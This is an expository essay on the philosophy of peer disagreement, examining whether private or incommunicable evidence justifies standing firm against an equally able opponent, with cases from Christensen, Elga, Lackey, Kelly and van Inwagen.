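# Private evidence as a reason to stand firm when an equal disagrees

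## Why disagreement between equals is a problem, and where private evidence comes in

The epistemology of disagreement is the study of what a person should believe when someone who seems just as able and well informed has reached the opposite conclusion. It deals with questions that have a right answer, such as whether a defendant is guilty or whether rain is coming, not matters of taste. The problem is old (the Greek sceptics treated unresolved disputes as grounds for suspending judgement), but many of the arguments philosophers now use date from the 2000s. One of them is that a person may keep her opinion because she has private evidence, which she can report having but cannot share.

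You and four friends finish dinner, agree to add a 20% tip and split the total evenly. You do the sum in your head and become confident that each of you owes $43. One of your friends also does it in her head and becomes just as confident that each owes $45. The two of you have done this many times and usually agree, and when you don't, she is right as often as you are. Tonight neither of you is unusually tired, has drunk more than the other, or feels more or less sure than usual. Christensen (2007) devised this case in *Epistemology of Disagreement* and thought it obvious that you should become much less confident in $43, and should probably give the two figures about equal credence (degree of confidence expressed as a probability). This doesn't mean believing that each share is $44. Most philosophers who reject his general view still accept this verdict.

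Almost everyone has convictions about politics, morality or religion that equally clever and well-read people reject. If the restaurant case is the right model, most of those convictions should weaken a good deal. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian moral philosopher, stated the principle in a passage quoted in Kelly's *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005). He held that if someone's judgement conflicts with mine, and I have no better grounds for blaming the mistake on her than on myself, comparing the two should bring me to "a state of neutrality". Christensen accepts that result for much of philosophy and thinks it healthy. Peter van Inwagen is among those who find it intolerable, and he suspects that he must have some insight his opponents lack. He is disputing Sidgwick's condition, since someone with private evidence claims to have better grounds for blaming the other person.

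### Who counts as an equal

Philosophers call an equal in a disagreement an "epistemic peer", a term with two meanings that differ in cases involving private evidence. On the strict definition, which Kelly uses, two people are peers on a question if they are equally familiar with the evidence and arguments bearing on it and equally endowed with general virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. Feldman and Warfield (2010), in *Disagreement*, a collection of essays on the subject, describe this as an idealization that real pairs of people will rarely if ever meet exactly. Kelly thinks ordinary standards for "equally intelligent" are about as loose as those for "the same height", which two people can meet even if a precise enough measurement would show a difference.

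On the loose definition, a peer is someone about as likely as you to be right on the question, judged before the disagreement came to light, whatever their evidence and virtues. Elga (2007) gives the most careful version in *Reflection and Disagreement*, where you count your friend as a peer if you think the two of you would be equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed.

You can rate someone as your equal in general and still not rate her as your equal if the two of you disagree. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) gives an example about global warming. You are very confident that the world is warming, and you think Taylor is as good a judge of the matter as you are, since she knows and respects the same expert consensus. You therefore expect her to agree. If you were asked in advance what you would think if she denied it, you might well say there was a 95% chance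 that you were right and she was wrong. The case is different for two students who have done the same mathematics homework for years and whose record is even. When their answers differ, his has been right 40% of the time, hers 40%, and neither 20%. Disagreement is a problem in cases like this, where you expect each side to be equally likely to be right when they disagree.

Private evidence can exist only between loose peers. Strict peers have the same evidence by definition, so if I have evidence that you lack, we are not strict peers. Critics have stressed this point. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, which opens a discussion of Jonathan Matheson's defence of the equal weight view, objects that steadfast appeals to private evidence leave the two parties only apparent peers, so the original puzzle goes unanswered. The objection is fair under the strict definition, but people rarely face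 disagreements between strict peers. Loose peers can be equally reliable on different evidence, like two doctors who examined the same patient on different days.

A harder version of the complaint supposes that I have good private evidence and you have nothing to set against it. Then I was better placed than you on this question all along, and we were not even loose peers, whatever I thought beforehand. So if I stand firm on private evidence, I am claiming that you are not quite my equal on this one point. That may be true, but I need a reason to think so, even if nobody has established that we are peers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to weight. Hardly any two people weigh exactly the same, but if we cannot tell which of two people is heavier, we should act much as we would if they weighed the same.

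### The equal weight view and the ways around it

Conciliationism is the view that learning of a peer's disagreement should make you less confident. The strongest form of it is the equal weight view, on which a peer's opinion counts exactly as much as your own. Against both stands the steadfast view, that it can be rational to keep your opinion unchanged when a peer disagrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy analyses the equal weight view into three claims:

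- Defeat: learning that a peer disagrees gives you a reason to think that you are mistaken. A reliable person's word is evidence for someone who has no opinion yet, and it is hard to see why it should stop being evidence for someone who has one.
- Equal Weight: that reason is as strong as the reason your own opinion gives you to think that you are right. How much anyone's word is worth depends on how well placed she is to judge, and peers are equally well placed.
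- Independence: your reasons for discounting a peer's opinion must not rest on the reasoning in dispute. Without some such rule, as Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011), points out, a layman could dismiss a crowd of experts on the ground that they are wrong.

Under Independence, you can discount your friend's figure at the restaurant on the grounds that she has had too much wine, but not on the grounds that the answer is $43.

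Elga has a further argument against favouring yourself. You and a friend, whom you consider an equally good judge, watch a long series of horse races. You each write down the winners and never learn the official results. Suppose you may be 70% confident that your list is correct whenever the two differ. After a hundred disagreements, you would expect to have been right in about seventy, and you would be almost certain that you were the better judge, even though you had learned only that your lists differed. Elga rightly calls that absurd. But, as he says, the argument applies to people who start with no reason to favour themselves, and anyone who appeals to private evidence claims to have such a reason.

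In the simplest cases, giving equal weight to a peer's opinion means averaging, so if one peer's confidence is 0.7 and the other's is 0.3, both move to 0.5. But equal weight does not always require averaging. In an example from Christensen's later paper, a thinker reaches a confidence of 0.92 after lowering it to allow for his own fallibility, then learns that a peer has reached 0.91, presumably in the same way. Her opinion is some evidence that he did not blunder, so he should become more confident than 0.92, whereas averaging would make him less confident.

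Private evidence is only one of several grounds for the steadfast view. Another depends on rejecting the Uniqueness Thesis, which holds that a body of evidence supports at most one attitude to a claim. If the thesis is true and two people with the same evidence disagree, at least one of them has misjudged the evidence, and neither can assume it was the other. If the thesis is false, both may be reasonable. Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, rejects the thesis and imagines two people with identical evidence, one with a credence of 0.7 and the other slightly lower, who each regard the other's credence as reasonable. He asks why either of them should adjust their credence.

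That is persuasive for small gaps, but much less so for large ones with something at stake. Christensen describes two doctors who have studied the same patient and find that only two diagnoses are possible. One doctor gives the simpler diagnosis a probability of 65%, and the other gives it 35%. If the simpler diagnosis is right, the best treatment is excruciating. Suppose the first doctor grants that his colleague's figure has just as much support as his own. If he orders the excruciating treatment anyway because he happened to arrive at 65%, he can't justify it well to the patient.

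Kelly's earlier paper took another route, which depends on distinguishing first-order from higher-order evidence. First-order evidence bears directly on the claim, such as the prices on the bill or the patient's symptoms. Higher-order evidence is about how good your evidence or reasoning is. Christensen's example is a doctor who has just worked out a dose when she learns that someone gave her a drug earlier that makes 99% of people botch such calculations. This tells her nothing about the patient, but she clearly must have the dose checked, even if she later turns out to be in the 1% the drug doesn't affect. A peer's contrary opinion is a milder kind of higher-order evidence. Kelly's early position was that it need not change my view. My opinion and my peer's cancel out, the original evidence remains, and if I read that evidence correctly in the first place, I may keep my belief.

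Christensen replied with a larger example, in which seventeen diners, all expert mental calculators, agree on $45. If all that matters is which figure the bill supports, an ordinary calculator who got $43 could ignore all seventeen, which would be grossly irrational even if $43 were correct. Kelly has since given up the cancelling argument and now holds that the original evidence and the peers' opinions both count.

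Unlike these routes, private evidence allows two people to disagree without either having reasoned badly even if Uniqueness is true, because Uniqueness concerns a single body of evidence. My opponent's verdict on her evidence is then no sign that I misread mine, but this alone doesn't justify standing firm. Christensen imagines two friends who have each polled a different but comparable sample and got conflicting results. Neither need have made a mistake in reasoning, since one sample may have been unrepresentative. Each should still move towards the other, because neither has grounds for thinking that the bad sample was her friend's. If one sample was a little smaller, the friend who took the larger may favour her own result somewhat, but she should still move a good way. Standing firm therefore requires evidence that is better, not merely different, and some reason to think it is better.

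### Evidence that one person cannot hand over

The friends can pool their poll samples, which removes the puzzle. Evidence can go unshared in three ways, and only two of them produce private evidence.

Some evidence cannot be transferred. If I seem to see someone standing on the lawn, I can tell you and you can believe me, but you still won't have the experience yourself. The same goes for a pain, a memory, or the impression that an argument is sound.

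Other evidence cannot be put into words at present. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is about to get worse but be unable to say what she has noticed, perhaps something about the breathing. With time or a good questioner, she might work out what it was, and it would then be ordinary evidence that anyone on the ward could check. Until then, her colleagues have only her report that she has noticed something.

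And some evidence is merely withheld. Elga's example is a man who has been secretly seeding the clouds while his weather forecaster, knowing nothing of it, puts the chance of rain at 5%. This causes no philosophical difficulty, and Elga has a formula for it. If you trust the forecaster's judgement completely and know something that she does not, your probability for a claim H should be

P(H | she has probabilities P′) = P′(H | X),

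where P′ stands for her probabilities and X for your extra information. In words, believe what she would believe if someone told her your secret.

Secrets, then, are not private evidence in the sense that matters here. The formula is harder to apply to an experience or a hunch than to a secret, because you must be able to say what X is and have some idea of how a competent judge would respond to it. With the nurse's hunch, the only X anyone can state is "an experienced nurse has a bad feeling about this patient", which is a fact about the nurse. Much of the disagreement over private evidence is about whether the feeling itself is stronger evidence for her than that report is for others.

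Any candidate of this kind is a claimed symmetry-breaker, a consideration that gives one party reason to think that she, and not her peer, is the one more likely to be right. Three questions test whether it succeeds:

1. What do I have that my peer lacks?
2. What reason have I to think that she has nothing to match it?
3. Does that reason stand apart from the reasoning in dispute?

Sometimes the answers come easily. In another of Christensen's examples, a friend thinks it moderately likely that I had cereal this morning, while I vividly remember bacon and eggs. I have the memory. If she was not at the table, she has nothing like it, and I know that she was not there whatever it was that I ate. I can keep my belief with a clear conscience. At the restaurant the answers run out almost at once: I have a feeling of having done the sum properly, and so does she. (A friend who announced that the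 shares were $450 each, more than the entire bill, would be a different matter.)

In deep disputes, it can be hard to say what counts as "apart from the reasoning in dispute". Elga describes two friends, Ann and Beth, at opposite ends of the political spectrum, who disagree about abortion. Ann thinks Beth is also wrong about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, so she does not regard Beth as a peer on abortion. If Ann must set aside her views on those related questions too, Elga thinks there is no longer any fact about how reliable she takes Beth to be. Someone like Ann who tries to judge a friend's reliability apart from the disputed reasoning may therefore get no definite answer, which supports her less than a clear answer in her favor would.

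That test also assumes Independence, which some steadfast writers reject. Kelly's example is a man who denies the Holocaust because he is grossly ignorant of the evidence. If you may not use your own reasons for believing that it happened, Kelly doubts that you have much left to discount him with, and you would then have to move a long way towards his view. A conciliationist can answer that the man's ignorance is a fact about him, which Independence allows you to use. But if Kelly is right, good reasoning that both parties have in front of them can count against the one who rejects it, and the person who reasoned well can stand firm without private evidence.

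## Extreme disagreements and what I know about my own state of mind

The case for letting private evidence settle a disagreement is strongest when the other person's answer is absurd. Suppose your friend at the restaurant says each share is $450, more than the whole bill, instead of $45. Christensen thinks you need hardly change your mind, and nearly everyone agrees. He allows a tiny adjustment for the remote chance that someone quietly ordered a very expensive wine and you misread the total. Other philosophers have imagined a friend who denies that a third person is at the table when you can plainly see one, or who insists that 2 + 2 = 5. Nobody thinks you should then regard 4 and 5 as equally likely.

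Yet a minute ago you considered this friend your equal at arithmetic. The natural reply is that $450 can't be right, so she must have made a mistake. Independence seems to rule out that reply, because the reply relies on the reasoning she disputes. If the reply is nevertheless a good one, Independence is false, and people in much more contentious disputes could perhaps dismiss their opponents in the same way. So the reason you may stand firm here matters a good deal, even though almost nobody doubts that you may.

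### Three explanations

Lackey (2008), in *A justificationist view of disagreement's epistemic significance*, argues that a peer's disagreement sometimes has force and sometimes has none, depending on how much justified confidence a person had in her belief and what she knows about her own situation. Lackey calls this knowledge personal information, meaning what a person knows about her own attention and soundness of mind and cannot know as well about anyone else. Besong, in *Disagreeing with Confidence*, quotes her examples. I may know that I am not depressed, exhausted or suffering side effects from medication, without knowing that all of this is true of you. If you then deny something that I have excellent reason to believe, I may conclude that something is wrong with you and stop regarding you as a peer. Lackey would say the same whether we disagreed about arithmetic or about the location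 of a restaurant where I have been eating for fifteen years.

Lackey thinks such cases show that we should reject Independence. Ernest Sosa, another critic of the principle, agrees that my only reason to stop treating my opponent as an equal is that he disagrees with me, and that this reason isn't independent of our dispute.

Christensen keeps Independence and has explained the verdict in two ways. In his 2007 paper, he argues that you have compared the share with the total, a check your friend probably hasn't made. That comparison is far safer than adding a tip and dividing by five in your head, and anyone who made it would have rejected $450 at once. You can cite the kind of reasoning you used without assuming that your answer is right.

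That seems correct, but the check isn't private evidence, because you can tell your friend, "That's more than the whole bill." A friend who has misplaced a decimal point will look again and withdraw the answer. The hard cases are the friend who looks again and still says $450, and the friend who has been as careful as you have.

His later paper deals with these through a case he calls Careful Checking. You work out your share with pencil and paper, check it, redo it several ways on a reliable calculator, and get $43 every time. Your friend then announces $45. You saw her writing figures and pressing buttons, and she assures you that she went slowly, felt clear-headed and got the same answer repeatedly. Many people feel you should still be nearly as confident in $43 as before, and Christensen largely shares the feeling.

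Christensen argues that two competent people who had really done all that checking would almost never reach different answers, so something strange has probably happened. One of you may be drunk or psychotic and only appearing to check, or may be lying for fun or as part of a psychology experiment. You know that you aren't lying, and you can be fairly sure that you were paying attention and have no memory of taking drugs. You can't be nearly as sure of these things about your friend. Her assurances help less than they seem to, because a practical joker would give the same ones. Christensen calls what you know about yourself here personal information, a term Lackey used only for malfunctions of the mind and that he extends to sincerity.

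None of this uses the $43 figure. Christensen points out that you could have gone through the whole argument before the bill arrived, so it can't depend on your reasoning about the bill. Personal information therefore breaks the symmetry without violating Independence.

Elga reaches the same verdict from the equal weight view itself. In his version, you calculate that each share is $28 and your friend calculates $280. He says you should ask how likely you thought it was, before doing the sum, that you would be right if the two of you disagreed in circumstances like these. The circumstances include her answer seeming insane to you, because you are much surer that $280 is wrong than that $28 is right. Most people would have said beforehand that a friend who gave an insane answer had probably made a mistake, so they may stand firm when it happens. But if you learn that she finds your answer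 just as insane, and that each of you has been right in about half of such disagreements, the two answers are again equally likely to be right.

For the simplest sums, such as 1 + 1 = 2, Elga suspects that the problem he found with Ann and Beth arises again, because you would have to set aside too much of your reasoning along with the sum. Christensen's approach seems better here. Before any dispute arises, you can say that an adult who sincerely denied that 2 + 2 = 4 would be very unusual, and that one who pretended to deny it would be much less unusual.

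The three explanations overlap a good deal. Elga tells you which probability to use, and Christensen explains why it is high. Lackey differs from both in counting your justified confidence in the disputed belief as part of what entitles you to stop treating your friend as an equal. Christensen takes that confidence mostly as a sign that you used a reliable method.

### The same knowledge in two different cases

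An obvious objection is that you also know you are sober and sincere in ordinary disagreements. If you and your friend each do a sum once in your heads, and you get $43 while your friend gets $45, you should give the two figures roughly equal credence. Why does personal information justify standing firm in the extreme case but not in this one?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that you and your friend each make an ordinary slip in mental arithmetic 5% of the time. She is also joking or impaired 1% of the time, and you know that you are neither. The chance that she is at fault is then about 6%, compared with 5% for you. The odds that the fault is hers are about 6 to 5, so you are about 55% likely to be right, which is barely better than even.

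In the extreme case, suppose that either of you would make a slip as gross as $450 only once in 10,000 attempts, or 0.01% of the time, and that the chance that she is joking or impaired is still 1%. The chance that she is at fault is now 1.01%, against 0.01% for you, so the odds are 101 to 1. What you know about your own state of mind hasn't changed. But an ordinary slip, which you can't rule out for yourself, is now a much less likely explanation than joking or impairment, which you can rule out for yourself but not for her.

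If s is the chance of a slip and j the chance that your friend is joking or impaired, the odds that she is at fault are roughly

(s + j) : s, or 1 + j/s to 1.

(This ignores the small chance that you have both gone wrong.) Only the size of j relative to s matters. Christensen makes the same point without numbers, and accepts that even in the ordinary case you may favour your own answer very slightly.

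The exact figures don't matter much. A joker might prefer a plausible wrong figure, but even if only half of your friend's jokes and lapses would produce something like $450, the odds are still 51 to 1 in your favor. The assumption that you know your own condition matters much more. If there is a 0.1% chance that you are impaired without noticing it, your chance of being at fault in the extreme case rises from 0.01% to 0.11%, and the odds drop from 101 to 1 to about 9 to 1. If you were as likely to be impaired without knowing it as your friend is to be joking or impaired, the odds would be even and you would have no useful private evidence.

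Christensen describes a case in which personal information is no help. He imagines taking part in trials of a drug that ruins people's algebra but leaves them feeling clear-headed, and having seen tapes of himself on the drug, heatedly defending obvious mistakes. If he has just swallowed a pill that may be either the drug or a placebo, he can't tell which it was from how clear-headed he feels, and he should be much less confident than usual of any algebra he does. Personal information is good evidence only to the extent that people can notice the things that disrupt their reasoning. They can notice most of them, for example by feeling dizzy or remembering that they took something.

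In the extreme case, much of your reason for standing firm is a reason to doubt that you and your friend really disagree. If she is joking, she believes what you believe. That reason is good enough at the restaurant, but it won't help anyone who knows that their opponent is sincere.

### Long disputes between careful people

In most controversies that worry philosophers, the opponents mean what they say. *What should we do when we disagree?* (2010), another of Lackey's papers, opens with two colleagues who have argued for ten years about whether God exists. They know the same arguments and evidence and have the same intellectual virtues and vices. Neither can seriously suppose that the other has been drunk or joking all that time.

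The formula can be applied to this case, again with invented numbers. The question is hard, so suppose that each colleague had a 30% chance of getting it wrong, and that years of acquaintance have cut the chance that the other is insincere or deranged to one in 10,000. The odds that the other is at fault are then about 30.01 to 30. Personal information makes less difference here because acquaintance has made j smaller and the difficulty of the question has made s much larger. Christensen draws the same conclusion more generally: people virtually never disagree about whether 2 + 2 = 4, and even if they may stand firm when they do, it doesn't follow that they may stand firm in disputes where they often disagree.

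One might answer that I know not only that I am sober and sincere, but also that I have read the other side carefully and wanted to get the answer right. But bias is hard to detect in oneself. In one of Christensen's examples, a friend is sure that her child is the best violinist in his school and can't understand why he isn't first chair. I have heard the boy play many times and think otherwise. I have good reason to discount her opinion, because I know that parents tend to overrate their children. She could examine her own state of mind honestly and find only a sincere, attentive listener with a gifted son. Here I know something important about her reliability that she doesn't, which is the opposite of what the argument from personal information requires.

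Lackey thinks the asymmetry nearly always exists, since I usually know better that I'm not distracted, short of sleep or melancholy than that my opponent isn't. I agree, but in a long dispute the asymmetry is usually far too small to matter. Besong argues that Lackey's view, taken literally, makes strongly justified beliefs almost immune to disagreement, because the asymmetry is nearly always present.

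He tests this with an old example about a library thief. Keith sees a man hide a book under his coat and recognises him as Tom Grabit, a student he has often seen in his classes. He calls out Tom's name and the man runs. Keith's colleague Terence, who also knows Tom well, says it can't have been him, because Tom had told him that he would be at a conference thousands of miles away and that he has an identical twin. Keith had excellent grounds for his belief, and he knows more about his own state of mind than about Terence's. On the strong reading of Lackey's view, he may stay exactly as confident as before. Besong is surely right that this would be dogmatic.

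A defender could say that the news about the twin is new evidence and that Lackey is concerned only with the bare fact of disagreement. Besong replies that Lackey explicitly means her view to cover ordinary disputes, in which people have different evidence. It doesn't help either to say that you may stand firm unless what your opponent tells you would, if true, undermine your belief. In Careful Checking, your friend tells you that she did the sum correctly on a calculator, and if that were true, you would be wrong. The amended rule would therefore make you give way in the kind of case the theory was meant to explain.

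Michael Bergmann defends the weaker view that strong justification and personal information protect a belief only when the most reasonable response is to think the other person mistaken. Besong finds this more plausible but objects that Bergmann hasn't said when that response is the most reasonable. Comparing s and j partly answers this for simple cases. A sober and attentive person can easily mistake one identical twin for the other, so once Keith hears about the twin, he no longer needs to suppose anything strange about Terence to explain why they disagree. If no everyday mistake could explain the disagreement, Keith would have been entitled to wonder whether something was wrong with Terence.

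### Whether being very sure is enough

Someone in a long controversy may stop appealing to personal information and rely on her confidence alone. She has been through the argument many times and is as sure of it as she is that $450 is too much, and she may think that is enough to justify standing firm.

Christensen has several cases that suggest it isn't. The first is the ordinary restaurant case, except that I am better at arithmetic. If I have been right in 99% of my sums, I may start out 99% confident that our shares are $43 each, but if my friend's record is as good as mine, my confidence gives me virtually no reason to think that the mistake is hers.

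In his second case, I am far more confident. A lottery has a million tickets, each with three six-digit numbers whose sum is entered in the draw. My friend has one ticket, so before I check it I am already 99.9999% sure that she has lost. I add up her numbers in my head, compare the total with the winning number in the newspaper and find no match. Then she does the addition herself and says that she has won. Christensen thinks my confidence should fall a long way, provided I can rule out a joke.

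The 5% slip rate from earlier shows how far my confidence might fall. If the ticket won, a one-in-a-million event happened and I slipped, which has a 5% chance. If it lost, my friend slipped, also a 5% chance, and her wrong total matched the winning number. That match is another one-in-a-million event if wrong totals are spread evenly over the million tickets. The two explanations are equally likely, so my confidence that she lost should drop from 99.9999% to about 50%. The proviso about jokes is essential because even a 1% chance that she is teasing me would far exceed the chance of either explanation. Until I had ruled that out, I should go on thinking that she had lost.

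Being very confident is evidently different from having a belief that will hold up against a contrary report. Worsnip (2014), in *What Disagreement about Disagreement?*, uses what he calls net resilience to separate cases where you should revise your credence a lot from those where you shouldn't. Philosophers of probability generally use "resilience" to mean how stable a credence is as new evidence comes in. My credence that the ticket had lost was extremely high but not at all resilient, since one careful reading of the ticket could overturn it.

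High confidence often goes with a good reason to stand firm. If I am very sure of a conclusion, I have usually reached it by a reliable method, and two people who use a reliable method on the same evidence seldom disagree. So when a stranger contradicts me, I have some reason to suspect that she used a less reliable method. But that reason disappears once I learn that she used the same method and uses it as well as I do.

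Christensen's last case is about two friends who can "see" whether an eight-digit number is prime without consciously calculating. Both are almost always right. One day they look at the same number, and one "sees" that it is prime while the other "sees" that it isn't. As far as each can tell, the other isn't drunk, tired or joking. Christensen thinks that both should become less confident, even though the answer still looks just as obvious to each of them.

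## The claim to an insight that cannot be communicated

In the prime-number case, one friend might insist that she sees the answer and the other only thinks he does. Peter van Inwagen, an American metaphysician, has made nearly that claim about David Lewis, one of the most admired philosophers of the late twentieth century, with whom he disagreed for many years. In *Is It Wrong Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone to Believe Anything* (1996), van Inwagen lists three of his beliefs that Lewis rejected. One is that free will is incompatible with determinism, the doctrine that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. The others are that unrealized possibilities are not physical objects, and that people are not four-dimensional objects, extended in time as well as space. Lewis knew and perfectly understood every argument van Inwagen could give for these beliefs.

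Joking and drunkenness can't explain this disagreement. The two men had talked and corresponded for years. *The Epistemology of Disagreement* (Whitaker 2020) quotes a passage from van Inwagen's *Listening to Clifford's Ghost* (2009) that calls Lewis scrupulously honest and recalls a talented young philosopher who found him scarily clever.

Yet van Inwagen is confident that he is right. He says he doesn't know how he can be entitled to this confidence, but his "best guess" is that he has some philosophical insight into these three questions that Lewis, for all his merits, lacks. The insight must be incommunicable, or at least he doesn't know how to communicate it, because he has told Lewis everything he can and Lewis still disagrees.

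### Why he made the guess

Van Inwagen accepts a version of the Uniqueness Thesis, so he thinks that one body of evidence cannot support both his view and Lewis's. If he and Lewis had exactly the same evidence, he has three options, none of which he finds appealing. He can say that Lewis was irrational, which is hard to believe. He can say that they both were, and then he should give up his own view. Or he can say that they were both rational, which conflicts with Uniqueness. If van Inwagen has an insight that Lewis lacked, they could both have been rational without conflicting with Uniqueness, because their evidence was different.

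Van Inwagen admits that the guess may be wrong. But he is sure that there must be some good answer, since otherwise nobody could be justified in holding a philosophical view that equally qualified people reject. That would rule out nearly every philosophical view. He doubts that 95% of American analytic philosophers of his generation agreed on any important thesis. He uses "philosophical scepticism" for the state of someone who has listened to all the debates and never declared a winner. He knows no philosopher in that state and doesn't want to be forced into it.

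He thinks the same is true of politics. Learned and honest people disagree about whether capital punishment deters murder, and few of those who notice this give up their political opinions. He is inclined to think he has an incommunicable insight here too, but he will say for sure only that something justifies him in rejecting political scepticism, or at least that something might.

Not wanting to be a sceptic is a reason to look for an answer, but a weak reason to think that one exists. Christensen accepts a good deal of scepticism about philosophy. Scepticism may also require giving up less than van Inwagen suggests. Bögner, Meyer, Schnieder and colleagues (2018), in *Rational Peer Disagreement upon Sufficient Evidence*, note that his worry concerns only positive theses. "Utilitarianism is not an acceptable ethical theory" doesn't count as one, so a philosopher could hold no positive theses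 and still spend a career refuting other people's. Van Inwagen sees a kind of heroism in that, but he isn't willing to do it himself.

Van Inwagen also uses the guess in an argument about religion. W. K. Clifford, a Victorian mathematician, declared it wrong always, everywhere and for anyone to believe anything on insufficient evidence. Later writers have used his principle against religious belief and almost nothing else. Van Inwagen asks them what they mean by evidence. If they mean the kind that a court or a laboratory can examine, including written arguments, then most philosophical and political beliefs also lack sufficient evidence, since otherwise people who had studied it would agree much more than they do. If evidence can include incommunicable insight, nobody can be confident that religious believers lack such insight.

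That is a fair point against a double standard, but it makes insight very easy to claim. Van Inwagen doesn't think everyone who claims insight has it. He asks whether anybody believes that Carnap and Heidegger, who disagreed about almost everything, were both justified in their philosophical beliefs, or Henry Kissinger and Kim Il-Sung in their political ones. So he needs a way to tell which side has the insight, and he doesn't offer one.

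In a blog post, *Beware of Disagreeing with Lewis*, the economist Robin Hanson called van Inwagen's disagreement with Lewis a clear case of bias and said that people in van Inwagen's position should at least be much less certain. A reader replied that Hanson could just as well have called the post "Beware disagreeing with van Inwagen", since the two men were equals by any outward test. The reader was right that van Inwagen had no more reason to give way than Lewis had, but if they were equals, both had reason to be less certain, which is much of what Hanson was asking for.

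In *Reasonable Disagreement*, another contributor to the same blog built an argument on van Inwagen's behalf. Philosophers disagree on many important questions, the beliefs they can communicate don't adequately explain why, and so they must have beliefs they can't communicate. The second step is doubtful. Van Inwagen himself remarks that a philosopher may agree with his old teacher about everything, which suggests that training explains some of the disagreement. Even if the argument works, it applies to Lewis as much as to van Inwagen, and it doesn't show whose incommunicable beliefs are true.

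### Evidence that its owner can't put into words

The word "insight" is vague, but van Inwagen gives examples in *We're Right. They're Wrong* (2010), in a passage that Whitaker quotes. He sometimes knows that his wife is angry when nobody else does, and he can't explain how he knows. Chicken sexers, who sort newly hatched chicks by sex, are a favourite example among philosophers of people who can tell without being able to say how. Mathematicians are often certain that something is true before they can prove it. As van Inwagen understands it, Kurt Gödel was convinced that the number of points on a line is aleph-2, the third smallest size of infinity.

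Evidence counts as incommunicable if the person can't articulate it at the time, as when the nurse has a hunch about her patient. Bögner and colleagues quote van Inwagen's remark in *Listening to Clifford's Ghost* that such evidence needn't be impossible in principle to articulate.

The examples make a good case that people have evidence they can't state, but they don't show that van Inwagen has such evidence about free will, or that Lewis had none. They are convincing because someone can check them. You can ask the wife whether she is angry, and the chicks' sex becomes clear as they grow up. Van Inwagen himself takes mathematicians' hunches seriously because they often find the proofs later. (Gödel's hunch is an exception, since the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute it.) Nobody has settled the question of free will in a way that would let us count whose hunches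 were right. Experiments can measure how often a feeling of insight is accurate on questions that do have known answers.

A person who claims a symmetry-breaker has to say what reason there is to believe in it and whether that reason is independent of the reasoning in dispute. Van Inwagen's only reason to think that Lewis has no insight to match his own is apparently that Lewis rejects the three theses. That reason isn't independent, because Lewis's rejection shows a lack of insight only if the theses are true. Anyone who accepts Independence therefore has to set that reason aside.

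Van Inwagen concedes in *Listening to Clifford's Ghost* that Lewis could have said the same about him, and Richard Feldman makes this symmetry the centre of his reply to appeals to private evidence. If Lewis had guessed that he had an insight into free will that van Inwagen lacked, he would have had exactly as much support for saying so. A real insight may justify the person who has it, even if someone with an illusory one would say all the same things, but that doesn't help either man find out whether his own insight is real.

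### Too many insights for one person

In *We're Right. They're Wrong*, van Inwagen raises an objection against himself, which Boyce and Hazlett set out in detail in *Multi-Peer Disagreement and the Preface Paradox*. You defend a doctrine called Ism because you think you can see that something entails it. Your opponents, the Nisimists, are as able as you are, but they don't see the entailment. You might say that their minds generally work as well as yours, but that some accidental feature of your mind has let you see what they can't. That claim is modest enough. Kelly made a similar point about two equally skilled chess players, one of whom still wins some games, perhaps decisively.

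A claim to an insight you can't communicate is harder to believe when you have to make it in many disagreements. Van Inwagen accepts many philosophical claims that able philosophers deny, and he asks whether he is to believe that "some neural quirk" has given him evidence the others lack in every one of these disputes. He can't believe that it is the same quirk each time, because that would suggest he has a superior mind and the others aren't his equals after all. He also can't believe that it is a different quirk each time, because then many lucky accidents would all have happened to him.

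To illustrate how quickly this gets worse, suppose that exactly one side has the insight in every dispute, and that each side is equally likely to have it. The chance that van Inwagen has it on all three of the questions on which he opposed Lewis is 1 in 8, which is unremarkable. The chance that he has it in twenty separate disputes is about one in a million. Whitaker says that one could simply accept this improbability, and remembers hearing the philosopher Richard Swinburne remark, apparently seriously, on how unlikely it was that he, Swinburne, had started out with all the correct beliefs.

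Boyce and Hazlett think the objection fails because it depends on an assumption that also produces the preface paradox. An author has researched every statement in her book carefully and reasonably believes each one. She also knows that even careful books usually contain errors, so she reasonably believes that at least one of her statements is false. The paradox arises only if reasonably believing each statement makes it reasonable to believe all of them together. Most philosophers who have written about the paradox deny this, because small risks of error add up. If you are 80% confident of each of twenty independent beliefs, the chance that all of them are true is about 1%.

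So you can think you are right in each dispute without thinking you are right in all of them, and you needn't believe in a one-in-a-million coincidence. Boyce and Hazlett say you should expect your opponent to be right in some of the disputes, though you may reasonably think you are right in most.

Expecting to be right in most of the disputes still assumes an unlikely coincidence, though a smaller one. If you are 80% confident in each of twenty disputed beliefs, you expect sixteen of them to be true. But if you and your opponents were equally likely to be right whenever you disagreed, your chance of being right in sixteen or more would be about 0.6%.

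Boyce and Hazlett see nothing absurd in this, because each of your opponents might also be right in most of her own disputes. That is possible for your opponents, but not for everyone. In any dispute over whether a claim is true, one party is right and the other is wrong, so over all such disputes people are right exactly half the time on average. If you and your opponents all do better than that, other people must do worse, and you would need a reason to think that you aren't one of them. Boyce and Hazlett have in mind reliability over a whole topic, where everyone can be right 90% of the time because people agree about most things. For private evidence, though, the relevant measure is how often you are right when you and a peer disagree, as it was for Elga's horse-race watchers.

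A better reply might start from how people come to hold philosophical views. Suppose you take sides only when something strikes you as plainly true. Then it is no coincidence that you have a strong impression in every dispute you are in, because you stayed out of all the others. But if your opponents take sides the same way, they have strong impressions too. The reply explains why you have an impression every time, though the accuracy of your impressions is as much of a coincidence as before.

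One quirk might also cover a family of related questions. Someone might be unusually good at judging arguments about possibility and necessity. It would then be no coincidence that she had an insight into both free will and unrealized possibilities, though she wouldn't be a better judge of capital punishment. But she is now claiming to be better than Lewis at a certain kind of question, and she should be able to find some evidence of it elsewhere. Perhaps she has often spotted mistakes in such arguments that other people later acknowledged. If so, she can tell people about her record and no longer needs to rely on private evidence alone.

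Van Inwagen has no answer to the objection. He has given up the idea that he has special evidence in every dispute, so he must say either that he and Lewis were both irrational or that they were both rational. If both were irrational, he should suspend judgement on almost everything that informed people dispute, and he finds that he can't. If both were rational, then two people can rationally reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and whatever makes their beliefs rational seems no more likely to lead to the truth than tossing a coin.

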